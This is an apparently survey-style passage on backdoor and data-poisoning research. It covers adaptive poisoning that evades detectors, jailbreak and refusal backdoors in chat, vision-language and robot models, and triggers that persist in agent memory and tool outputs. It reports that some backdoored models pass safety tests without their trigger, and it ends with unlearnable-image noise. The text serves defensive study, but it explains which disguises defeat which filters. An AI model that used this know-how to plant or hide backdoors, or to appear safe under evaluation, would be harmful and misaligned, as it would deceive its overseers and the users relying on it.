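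In *Adaptive-Blend*, half of the pictures with a trigger keep their labels. The attacker divides the trigger image into 16 pieces, adds a random half of them to each training picture, and uses the complete image at test time. In *Adaptive-Patch*, two thirds keep their labels. Each training picture gets one of four faint patches, and test pictures get two of the four at full strength.

Qi and colleagues compared these attacks with their ordinary counterparts on CIFAR-10, using 150 mislabeled pictures. The table shows what share of those pictures each defense removed. SCAn and SPECTRE are more elaborate methods for separating clusters.

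| Defense | BadNets | Adaptive-Patch | Blend | Adaptive-Blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0% | 10.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0% | 96.4% | 6.9% |

When a model was retrained on the data that remained after SPECTRE's filtering, Adaptive-Patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.8% and Adaptive-Blend 69.0%. The SPECTRE result is the most informative because activation clustering and SCAn had already missed ordinary Blend. Both parts of the design helped the attacks evade detection. Without the correctly labeled pictures, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned pictures in the Blend version.

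The attacks have to stay small, because they became much easier to detect with around 1,000 mislabeled pictures. Disguising them more also makes them less effective. Adaptive-Blend's attack success rate fell from 76.5% to 56.5%, even without any defense, when it used 450 correctly labeled pictures instead of 150.

Cognitive Distillation relies on mask size rather than clusters, and an attack that makes the model use more of the picture should enlarge the masks. In their adaptive tests, Huang and colleagues tried larger and more visible triggers, weaker triggers, and a training loss changed to spread the model's attention over the whole picture. The larger triggers worked only when they were about as big as the main object. With the altered loss, the AUROC stayed above 80% for patches, Blend and Dynamic. Three style-based attacks got larger masks, but their ASR fell to 40% or less. None of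 these tests used correctly labeled pictures with the trigger, which made a large difference against SPECTRE.

The adaptive test of the CLIP detector is narrower and covers a single patch trigger. Huang and colleagues let the attacker control training and add the SLOF score of the poisoned pictures to the loss. Detection improved slightly, from an AUROC of 99.86% to 100%. They explain that the attacker can make a picture look normal in one batch but not in every possible batch. An attacker who can only poison data would more likely copy Qi and colleagues by varying the trigger and leaving some captions correct. The results for three triggers with three targets, which had the highest ASR after filtering, suggest that variety could help the attacker.

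### Detectors designed with these attacks in mind

Newer detectors have much better reported results against Adaptive-Blend and similar attacks, usually because the defender has more information. *TED-LaST* (2025) uses the outputs of all the convolutional and linear layers, along with 200 clean pictures per class. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, its precision was at least 94.0% against both of Qi and colleagues' attacks, but the test sets contained equal numbers of poisoned and clean pictures. At 94% precision, the detector could be flagging about 6% of the clean pictures. In a dataset like CIFAR-10, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms for at most 150 poisoned pictures.

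*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses a CLIP model to check the suspect model's predictions. Its adaptive test randomly masked the stripes of the SIG attack and varied their strength. The defense missed many poisoned pictures but caught most of those with a strong trigger. The test poisoned 5% of the data, far more than Qi and colleagues did, so it provides little evidence about small attacks. The defense also depends on the CLIP model being trustworthy, which the birthday cake result gives some reason to doubt.

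An attacker can also confuse a detector by choosing a trigger that belongs to the target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested a small picture of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". Its detector remained effective until the face was fairly conspicuous. It also detected Adaptive-Blend with 98% accuracy.

An attacker with more control can train a model to give poisoned and clean pictures similar features. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested this attack against a defense that steers the two kinds of picture into different branches of the network during training. The attack success rate was 80.84% without the defense and 1.90% with it. According to the paper, the similarity came from the attacker's special loss and largely disappeared when the defender trained without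 it. Qi and colleagues' attacks avoid this weakness because the disguise is in the data itself.

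## Backdoors in language models, vision-language models and agents

Almost every defense described so far protects an image classifier that picks one label from a fixed list. A language model writes free text, a vision-language model writes text about pictures, and an agent uses such text to call tools or move a robot arm. An attacker can therefore choose almost any output. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), attackers also have more stages of training to poison, including pretraining, instruction tuning and training on human feedback.

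### Blending a suspect model with its original

A company trains a language model such as BERT on a large amount of general text and publishes the weights. Another party then fine-tunes the model for a task, such as classifying film reviews, and may plant a backdoor while doing so. Someone repairing the fine-tuned model often has the original weights, and *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses them to remove the backdoor. Zhang was at Peking University, and Ma was the only author from Fudan.

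With $w^{\text{Pre}}$ for the original weights and $w^{\text{B}}$ for the suspect ones, the blend is

$$w^{\text{Mix}}=(1-m)\odot w^{\text{Pre}}+m\odot w^{\text{B}},$$

where $m$ is 0 or 1 for each weight, chosen at random. The share of ones, $\rho$, is the share of weights that the defender keeps from the suspect model. A $\rho$ of about 0.2 worked best in one test, so roughly four in five weights returned to their original values. The blend by itself classifies poorly, and the defender then fine-tunes it on a few clean sentences, 64 in most of the tests.

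Trigger words need separate treatment. Each word has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and fine-tuning on 64 sentences does little to the embedding of a rare word that appears in none of them. The defender therefore scores each word $i$ by how far its embedding has moved from the original, $\delta_i$, relative to the word's frequency $f_i$ in ordinary text:

$$s_i=\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\log\max(f_i,20)}.$$

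In one example, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1. The defender resets the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words to their original values.

The table gives averages over seven attacks on three review datasets, where the model labels each review positive or negative. The attack success rate (ASR) before any defense was 100%. The last column gives the accuracy of a clean BERT fine-tuned on only the 64 sentences.

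| Dataset | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, fine-pruning | ASR, Fine-mixing | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, Fine-mixing | Clean BERT, 64 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 16.64% | 91.70% | 89.53% | 76.10% |
| IMDB | 99.99% | 100% | 17.92% | 93.28% | 91.56% | 69.46% |
| Amazon | 100% | 99.69% | 12.03% | 95.46% | 93.55% | 82.57% |

Fine-tuning and fine-pruning, the two methods borrowed from image models, had almost no effect on the backdoors. Fine-mixing did much better. Ordinary mistakes may explain a good part of the remaining attack success rate, because the repaired models also misclassified between 6% and 10% of clean reviews. Fine-mixing clearly failed only against a trigger word on IMDB, which still worked 66.19% of the time.

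Zhang and colleagues raised $\rho$ until clean accuracy passed a threshold, usually two or three points below normal. A defender can do this without knowing the trigger, but the researchers measured accuracy on a full validation set. With only 64 sentences, one mistake changes the measured accuracy by 1.6 points.

Fine-mixing worked less well on two tasks that compare a pair of sentences, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. With 64 examples, the ASR remained between 15.40% and 88.71%, even when the defender accepted a loss of about ten points of accuracy. With 512 examples, a trigger sentence still worked 37.75% of the time on one task and 21.85% on the other. Fine-mixing also had little advantage at that size, since a clean BERT trained on the same 512 examples was only three to five points less accurate and had no backdoor.

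The method handled less familiar attacks on SST-2 fairly well. An attack that uses a sentence structure as its trigger succeeded 22.07% of the time against it, compared with at least 93% against three methods that look for suspicious words. An adaptive attack aimed at the embedding check still succeeded 21.85% of the time on SST-2 and 32.48% on a sentence-pair task.

### Outputs without a target class

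BERT is still a classifier in these tests, so the attacker has a target class. Generated text has no list of classes, which several earlier defenses need. Neural Cleanse, for example, runs a separate search for each class. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about $6\times10^{44}$ ten-word answers, too many to search one by one, so the defender would have to guess what the attacker wants before starting. The search is also harder with text, because it relies on adjusting pixels gradually, and words can't be changed that way.

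Anti-backdoor learning, which relies on a single target class, would probably work for some text backdoors and not for others. A language model predicts an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time,

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x),$$

and its loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If every poisoned example has the same answer, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the model can soon predict all of it and the loss should collapse as it does for "airplane". But suppose the backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, which is known as a *jailbreak*. Each poisoned example then has its own long answer. The model learns to comply, and there is no single output for the loss to converge on or for the defender to unlearn.

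The attack success rate (ASR) is also harder to interpret for language models, because many of them answer some harmful requests without any backdoor, whereas an ordinary image classifier rarely mistakes a dog for an airplane. In Li, Huang and colleagues' *BackdoorLLM* (2024), an unmodified Mistral-7B model complied with about 84% of harmful requests. Across five different attacks, the backdoored model complied with an average of 88.88% when the trigger was present. Without the 84% baseline, that figure would suggest a powerful backdoor.

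### Seven defenses on a chat model

*BackdoorLLM* is a benchmark with more than 200 experiments, covering eight attacks and six model architectures, from GPT-2 to Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The attacks poison training data, edit weights, steer the model's internal states or tamper with its written reasoning. The paper's first and last authors, Yige Li and Jun Sun, were at Singapore Management University, and Ma was at Fudan.

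Model size had opposite effects on two of these attacks. In a review-classification test, the weight-editing attack succeeded 99.54% of the time on GPT-2 and 60.69% on Llama-3-8B, which gave the attacker's answer 48.07% of the time even without the attack. On school mathematics problems, tampered reasoning produced the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted 8.6% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 84.4% on Llama-3-70B. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models don't follow the false reasoning well enough for the attack to work.

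They tested defenses only against data poisoning, since they found no public defenses for the other kinds of attack. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat with two kinds of backdoor, one that makes it refuse harmless requests and one that jailbreaks it. Six of the seven defenses were:

- fine-tuning on 100 clean instructions and answers;
- quantization, which stores the weights with only four bits each;
- pruning half of the weights;
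- changing the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each token;
- CleanGen, which looks for suspicious tokens during generation and replaces them;
- CROW, which trains the model under small adversarial perturbations with a penalty for inconsistency between its layers.

The table gives average results over five attacks. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

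| Defense | ASR left, refusal | ASR left, jailbreak | Perplexity, refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.99% | 83.82% | 7.66 |
| Quantization | 81.50% | 83.03% | 7.56 |
| Pruning | 27.20% | 85.66% | 11.93 |
| Temperature | 18.05% | 83.57% | 7.66 |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% | 7.66 |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% | 7.66 |

The 84.24% comes from the paper's table of attack results. Its table of defense results gives 96.14%, but the values in that column match, attack by attack, those for a different task, classifying reviews. This is almost certainly a copying error, because according to the text some defenses raised the ASR for jailbreaks, which is true only with the lower figure. Every defense would seem to lower the ASR by at least ten points from 96.14%, but only CleanGen lowers it from 84.24%, and differences of a point or so for the others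 mean little in a test with 120 prompts.

CleanGen's 42.22% is closer to normal than it looks, because the original model complied with 26.32% of these requests when the trigger words were present. The result for temperature is probably too favorable. The best setting against refusals was 3.0, which makes any model's text far more random, and the unchanged perplexity suggests that the perplexity measurement didn't capture this randomness.

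The seventh defense uses GPT-4 to check whether a prompt contains a trigger. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 had trouble finding the poisoned prompts in the refusal task.

*BackdoorLLM* gives two reasons why defenses work better against refusal backdoors than against jailbreak backdoors. A refusal backdoor has one fixed output, which a defense can easily suppress, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The choice of clean data may also matter. Training on ordinary instructions with helpful answers directly counters a backdoor that makes the model refuse, but this data contains almost nothing that counters a jailbreak. Adding harmful requests with refusals might help, although *BackdoorLLM* cites a study by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived further safety training.

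These models are also heavily poisoned. In the jailbreak experiments, 400 of the 800 fine-tuning examples carried the trigger, whereas most of the image tests poisoned 10% or less of the training data. The attack success rate was still between 81% and 86% with only 100 poisoned examples, but *BackdoorLLM* doesn't show how the defenses perform against attacks that use fewer poisoned examples.

Nay Myat Min, Long Pham, Yige Li and Jun Sun presented CROW in 2025. It most likely comes from Singapore Management University, and dblp doesn't list it among Ma's papers. Two of its four authors also ran the benchmark, so its failure against jailbreaks is more convincing than its success against refusals.

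*BackdoorLLM* cites three of the group's own image defenses (attention distillation, anti-backdoor learning and reconstructive neuron pruning) but doesn't test them. It doesn't test fine-mixing either, although the original weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat are public and a defender could try mixing them with those of a backdoored copy. The closest evidence on how these defenses would work in generative language models is still the group's test of unlearning and pruning on BERT, again a classifier. Judging by their titles on dblp, Ma's papers since 2024 on backdoors in generative models have been benchmarks and attacks.

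### Words outweigh pictures

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) extends the benchmark to models that answer questions about pictures. It covers 12 attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with about 1% of the training data poisoned. Fudan is the first of the paper's three institutions, and dblp lists Juncheng Li as first author and Ma and Jiang as the last two.

The attacker has one of five goals, two of which are refusals and jailbreaks, as before. In *malicious injection*, the model answers normally and then adds the attacker's text, such as an advertisement. In *concept substitution*, it replaces one thing with another in an otherwise normal answer. In *perceptual hijack*, it describes a picture the attacker chose instead of the real one. The table gives the ASR for three simple triggers, with LLaVA first and Qwen second.

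| Goal | Trigger word | Small patch | Pattern over the whole picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 100%, 99.9% | 0%, 5.2% | 97.3%, 64.3% |
| Malicious injection | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 93.5%, 29.9% |
| Jailbreak | 99.7%, 100% | 32.3%, 37.2% | 95.4%, 69.0% |
| Concept substitution | 73.0%, 77.5% | 17.1%, 19.9% | 70.2%, 36.3% |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4%, 99.0% | 0.6%, 3.0% | 93.8%, 72.2% |

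The patch, the standard trigger in the image experiments, barely worked, but it produced refusals more than 99% of the time when 5% of the data was poisoned.

When the attacker used a word and an image pattern together, the model mostly learned to respond to the word. The word alone was almost as effective as both for refusals, injections and jailbreaks, while the image pattern alone did not exceed 11.2% for any goal. A defender who looks for poisoned pictures, as the detector for CLIP's training data does, could therefore miss the more important part of the trigger.

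The backdoored LLaVA would appear safer than the original in a safety test that didn't include the trigger word. The original complied with 35.6% of harmful requests. After poisoning, the model complied with none unless the trigger word was present, presumably because the training data also included harmful requests paired with refusals.

*BackdoorVLM* reports no defense results, and its limitations section says that the benchmark doesn't yet properly support research on detecting or removing backdoors.

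### Robot arms

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot. The Fudan-led study *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on three such models in simulation and on one of them with a real seven-joint arm.

Attack success is hard to define here too. Some earlier attacks only aim to make the robot fail, and researchers count every failure as a success for the attack. But one of the models, SpatialVLA, completed only 14% to 23% of the tasks in the hardest test set even without a trigger, so an attack that did nothing would count as successful about 80% of the time on that set.

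The new attack in *AttackVLA* has to meet a stricter standard because the arm must carry out the attacker's entire sequence of actions. With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded 75.35% of the time on OpenVLA, 51.63% on SpatialVLA and 48.23% on π0-fast. On the real arm, π0-fast followed the attacker's sequence in 50% of trials with the trigger and completed 60% of its normal tasks without it. A written trigger again worked better than a visual one, averaging 66.68% against 46.21% across the three models in simulation. Using both triggers averaged 58.40%, which was lower than using the written one alone.

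Li and colleagues tried several defenses on OpenVLA that change or inspect its inputs while it runs.

| Defense | Targeted ASR |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.35% |
| Random noise on the images | 75.63% |
| Random changes to the instruction | 75.63% |
| Another language model checks the instruction | 54.67% |
| Noise on the images and changes to the instruction | 77.50% |
| Noise on the images and a check of the instruction | 55.95% |
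| A protective sentence before the instruction | 0% |

The last defense made the robot safe only by reducing its success on ordinary tasks to 0%. The check by another language model was the only defense that helped without doing this, but it left most of the attack intact. None of the defenses repairs the model or cleans its data, and it is still unknown whether pruning, distillation or data filtering would work on a robot model.

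### Automated attacks and agents

Researchers have so far written most test attacks by hand, which limits how many each defense is tested against. *AutoBackdoor* (2026), by Yige Li, Ma, Sun and others, uses an agent to produce them automatically. The attacks covered biased recommendations, invented facts, faulty code and manipulated peer reviews. They succeeded more than 90% of the time on Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-4o with a small number of poisoned examples, and existing defenses gave limited protection.

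All four require varied text, as jailbreaks do, so the weak defense results fit the pattern in *BackdoorLLM*. GPT-4o's weights are not public, so a customer who suspects that a fine-tuned version has a backdoor can't prune it or blend it with the original.

An agent works in many steps, and a trigger can appear in the user's request, the agent's memory or a tool's output. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), whose authors include Ma and Jiang, tracks triggers through agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and drive. In agents built on a GPT model, the trigger persisted into later steps in 43.58% of attacks on planning, 77.97% of those on memory and 60.28% of those on tool use.

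A trigger can persist in an agent without making it do what the attacker wants. Persistence still means that a filter on the user's request checks only one of the places where a trigger can enter. A trigger stored in memory could also return in a later task.

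## Making images unlearnable with error-minimizing noise

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang and colleagues protect photographs with *error-minimizing noise*, a faint pattern that drives a model's training loss on each photograph towards zero. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats that paper as the start of the field.

An earlier method, DeepConfuse (2019), also used faint noise to ruin deep networks. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 31.10%. But DeepConfuse needs five to seven days of GPU time even on simple datasets, while error-minimizing noise takes about an hour.

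### Two minimizations

The noise comes from a *surrogate model*, which stands in for whatever model a company might later train. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18. If $f'_\theta$ is the surrogate with parameters $\theta$, $\delta$ the noise on a picture $x$ with label $y$, and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel, they solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f'_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

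The inner minimization adjusts the noise and the outer one adjusts the surrogate's weights, and both lower the same loss. For CIFAR-10, the procedure alternates between them as follows:

1. Train the surrogate for ten steps on pictures with their current noise.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the noise on every picture in 20 small steps.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the noisy pictures. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to step 1.

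Each small step in the second stage moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss, then brings it back if it has gone too far:

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t-\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(f'_\theta(x'_t),y))\big).$$

Here the step size $\alpha$ is one tenth of $\epsilon$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the noise within $\epsilon$, which is usually 8/255. On a scale of 0 to 255, a pixel with a value of 120 can therefore move only between 112 and 128. If making the pixel brighter would raise the loss, the first step lowers its value to 119.2 and the second to 118.4. After ten steps in the same direction, it reaches 112 and stays there.

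Changing the minus sign in the formula to a plus gives *adversarial noise*, which raises the loss. Attackers normally use it to make a trained model misclassify a picture. Adversarial training minimizes the loss over the weights and maximizes it over the noise, whereas the method here minimizes it over both.

Huang and colleagues limit how long the surrogate trains between rounds. They don't explain why in detail, but a surrogate that had already learned the images' content would have a low loss without any noise, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce.

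Their explanation that the noise protects a picture by keeping the loss low can't be complete. A company's new model starts with random weights and a loss of about 2.3 on ten classes, with or without the noise. It has to learn something before its loss can fall, so the noise must also be easier to learn than the picture.

### One pattern per picture or per class

The noise comes in two forms. *Sample-wise* noise is different for each picture, as in the steps above. *Class-wise* noise is a single pattern shared by all pictures in a class.

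To make class-wise noise, the procedure updates the shared pattern one picture at a time, taking only one step on each so that the pattern doesn't fit any single picture too closely. It stops when the error rate reaches 10%. Huang and colleagues made the patterns from 20% of the training pictures and then added them to the whole training set. This took about 10% of the time needed to train a model normally, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise.

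Someone who obtains the original of one picture protected with class-wise noise can subtract it from the protected version to recover the noise pattern, then remove that pattern from every other picture of the same class. Sample-wise noise doesn't have this weakness, but whoever is protecting the pictures has to compute it for each new one.

The noise can also be generated from a different dataset. Huang and colleagues generated class-wise noise on ImageNet and applied it to CIFAR-10 by matching similar classes, such as zebras with horses and oxen with deer. The accuracy of three networks fell to around 10%, although they still learned something useful in the first epoch.

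### Accuracy on fully protected datasets

In the main tests, every training picture had added noise and the test pictures were clean. The table gives accuracy after training on the original pictures and on the protected ones. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the ImageNet subset, which has 100 classes.

| Network trained | CIFAR-10, sample-wise | CIFAR-10, class-wise | ImageNet subset, sample-wise | ImageNet subset, class-wise |
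| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11 | 91.27% → 29.00% | 91.57% → 16.93% | 48.66% → 11.38% | 71.38% → 2.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.42% → 18.89% | 94.37% → 13.45% | 61.58% → 11.12% | 79.68% → 2.70% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.04% → 20.25% | 95.12% → 14.71% | 63.76% → 15.44% | 80.52% → 3.28% |

The noise also works on networks other than the ResNet-18 used to generate it, though least well on VGG-11. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, VGG-11 still reached 35.91% accuracy with sample-wise noise, while the other three networks scored about 10% or less.

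These are large drops, but "unlearnable" somewhat overstates the effect of sample-wise noise. A model that scores 19.93% on ten classes is about twice as accurate as guessing, and one that scores 12.20% on 100 classes is about twelve times as accurate. Class-wise noise brings accuracy closer to chance on every dataset with more than ten classes.

The sample-wise test on ImageNet used only a fifth of the subset to save time, which explains the lower accuracy on original images. The noise limit was also 16/255, twice the limit for CIFAR-10.

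Other researchers have reproduced the main CIFAR-10 result fairly closely. Fowl and colleagues measured 19.85% for a ResNet-18, and Liu, Chen and Zhang measured 24.82% in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026).

### Random and adversarial noise

Huang and colleagues also tried random noise and adversarial noise on CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 8/255. Neither stopped the model from learning when each picture had its own noise, but both ruined the model by the end of training when all pictures of a class shared a pattern.

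Early stopping defeats class-wise random noise, but not error-minimizing noise in either form. Class-wise adversarial noise falls in between: accuracy peaks at about 50% during training.

Huang and colleagues wrongly concluded from these tests that error-minimizing noise was the only sample-wise noise that works. They had computed the adversarial noise in 20 steps. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and applied data augmentation while generating the noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting pictures was only 6.25% accurate, which is worse than guessing.

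An accuracy below 10% means that the model learned features but attached them to the wrong labels. Adversarial noise that makes a network classify a dog as a cat adds cat features to the picture. The company's model learns to associate those features with the label "dog", so it later labels clean pictures of cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues relabeled the noisy pictures to match the noise, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

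Adversarial noise requires a model already trained on clean data, so it's harder for a private person to make. But its success raises a question about the explanation for error-minimizing noise, because both kinds produce images that a model can't learn from, even though adversarial noise is meant to raise the loss and error-minimizing noise is meant to lower it.

### Noise as a shortcut

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for something that the different kinds of noise have in common. They separated the noise from the pictures, gave each piece of noise the label of its picture, and trained a linear model on the noise alone. Such a model gives each class $k$ its own weights $w_k$ and predicts the class with the highest weighted sum of pixel values:

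$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\ w_k\cdot\delta.$$

A linear model is too simple to recognize most objects, and it reached only 49.9% accuracy on the clean training images. It reached 100% on sample-wise error-minimizing noise and on two earlier kinds of noise, and 91.5% and 100% on two kinds of adversarial noise. These kinds of noise are therefore *linearly separable*, or nearly so, which makes them much easier cues than the images.

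In the original paper, Huang and colleagues saw no explicit link between sample-wise noise and the labels, but the linear model shows that there is one. Sample-wise noise seems to work much like class-wise noise, with some variation from image to image.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether such a link is enough by itself. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner per class, and turned each point into a pattern in which every value fills an 8×8 block of pixels. They scaled the patterns down to an average change of about six brightness levels and added them to the pictures. This takes a few seconds and needs only the pictures' labels.

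A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with these synthetic patterns had 13.54% accuracy, lower than the 19.93% for error-minimizing noise. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy was 11.0%. The basic effect therefore doesn't require the surrogate model or the alternating minimization.

Yu and colleagues call linear separability a sufficient condition, but one of their experiments shows that this needs qualifying. When they left out the blocks, the model's accuracy stayed high, although the patterns should have been just as separable. They had trained the models on randomly cropped and flipped pictures, which would damage fine patterns more than coarse ones, and a pattern has to survive any changes the trainer makes to the pictures to work as a shortcut.

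Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a network relies on the noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures protected with error-minimizing noise, then swapped the noise between pictures. The model mostly gave the label that went with the noise, whatever the picture showed. It was only 23.87% accurate on the same training pictures without noise.

They also argue that the noise makes a deep network behave more like a linear model. Their evidence is indirect, because they measure how much accuracy falls under a simple attack that works best on nearly linear models. The idea still led to a useful method, which uses a linear surrogate to make the noise in about 40 seconds. This noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 13%.

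The shortcut account fits error-minimizing noise well, but it doesn't cover every case. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) found an effective noise that linear models fit poorly, and Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*.

Noise that acts as a shortcut to a label might also work as a backdoor trigger. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding one class's pattern to test pictures of other classes. Class-wise adversarial noise had an attack success rate above 75% when only 20% of the training pictures carried it. Error-minimizing noise had to be on at least 80% of the training pictures to reach that rate. If only a few people protect their photographs with it, they are therefore unlikely to create a working backdoor by accident.

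### The original tests of augmentation and adversarial training

A company can try to damage the noise by changing the images during training. Huang and colleagues tested this with four kinds of data augmentation on fully protected CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Accuracy, sample-wise noise | Accuracy, class-wise noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 19.93% | 16.42% |
| Cutout (blanks out a square) | 19.30% | 14.62% |
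| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 22.40% | 16.19% |
| Fast AutoAugment (rotates pictures and changes contrast, brightness and sharpness) | 42.70% | 22.89% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of pictures and their labels) | 58.51% | 17.63% |

"Unlearnable Examples: Making Personal Data Unexploitable" describes the noise as fairly robust to data augmentation. This holds for class-wise noise, but Mixup recovered about half of the accuracy that sample-wise noise had removed. Later work found simpler ways around the noise, such as training on grayscale images.

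Different people would probably use different noise, which also weakens the protection. When Huang and colleagues made two noise patterns for each class and randomly gave each image one of them, accuracy was 25.41% with standard training and 56.20% with Fast AutoAugment. With one pattern per class, accuracy with Fast AutoAugment was only 22.89%.

Adversarial training worked better than any of the augmentations. It perturbs each training picture to raise the loss, so the model learns not to rely on small changes such as the noise. The model reached about 85% accuracy on protected pictures. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that adversarial changes to a protected picture can still raise its loss considerably, which leaves the model something to learn.

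Huang and colleagues compare this 85% with the 94.95% of a model trained normally on clean pictures, and attribute part of the ten-point gap to their noise. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data. Liu and colleagues measured accuracies between 80.59% and 88.31% for adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 8/255. The 85% is within that range, so the noise may have contributed little or nothing to the gap.

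Raising the noise limit to 24/255 lowered accuracy under adversarial training only to 79%. At that limit, a pixel with a value of 120 can take any value from 96 to 144, so the noise would probably be visible. The main drawback for the company is that adversarial training takes much more computing time than ordinary training.

### When only some of the pictures have noise

Few datasets would consist entirely of protected images, so Huang and colleagues protected a random share of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean. For comparison, they trained a model on the clean images alone.

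| Share protected | All pictures, sample-wise noise | All pictures, class-wise noise | Clean pictures only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 94.38% | 94.24% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.99% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 91.10% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 87.23% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | 16.42% | – |

The model was still about 87% accurate when 80% of the pictures were protected. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports 75.6% accuracy with only 5% of CIFAR-10 clean, for a later method derived from error-minimizing noise.

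These results show that the noise can't spoil a whole dataset unless almost every picture has it, but it largely works for someone who only wants to keep their own pictures from being useful. When 80% of the pictures had noise, adding those 40,000 protected pictures to the 10,000 clean ones raised accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Liu and colleagues explain why the protected pictures do so little harm to the rest. Let $p$ be the protected share, $L_u$ and $L_c$ the average losses on the protected and clean pictures, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One training step changes the loss on the clean pictures by approximately

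$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[p\,\nabla L_u+(1-p)\,\nabla L_c\big].$$

Liu and colleagues found that the two gradients were nearly orthogonal, so their dot product is close to zero and the clean loss changes by about $-\eta(1-p)\|\nabla L_c\|^2$ per step. With 80% of the pictures protected, each step makes about a fifth of the usual progress on the clean ones, so the protected pictures slow learning without pushing it in the wrong direction. They derived this for their own noise, but it also fits the results for error-minimizing noise.

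It also suggests that stronger protection for individuals wouldn't by itself spoil a shared dataset. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) attempts to lower overall accuracy when only part of the data is protected, using pixel changes of up to 25/255, about three times the usual limit.

Protecting a whole class has a very different effect from protecting the same number of random pictures, because it leaves the model with no clean examples of that class. Huang and colleagues added noise to every training picture of a bird in CIFAR-10. With class-wise noise, the model misclassified almost all clean test pictures of birds, while the other nine classes were hardly affected. Yu and colleagues repeated this with error-minimizing noise on one, three and five classes. Accuracy was between 1.1% and 3.1% on the protected classes and at least 93.8% on the others.

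### Protecting one person's face

In face recognition, each person is a class, so someone who protects all of their photographs protects a whole class, as with the birds. Huang and colleagues tested this on WebFace, a dataset of 10,575 people, by adding noise to all the training pictures of 50 of them. They made the noise using photographs of 100 other people from CelebA, since a private person wouldn't have the company's data.

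The trained model recognized the 50 protected people in 16% of their clean test pictures, compared with 86% for everyone else. In the same setting, Fowl and colleagues reduced the recognition rate for protected people to 8% with adversarial noise, and Yu and colleagues reduced it to 13.6% with synthetic patterns.

The test assumes that the company has no clean training pictures of the protected people. Most adults already have unprotected pictures online, and friends may post more. Huang and colleagues didn't test how many of these would undo the protection, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that a fairly small share could be enough.

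The noise was much less effective against *face verification*, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. A verification system turns each photograph into a list of features and compares the lists, so it can work on people absent from its training data. The model trained with 50 protected people still verified them well, though less well than the others. It had learned what distinguishes one face from another by training on the other 10,525 people, and earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite found that 2,622 people are enough for this.

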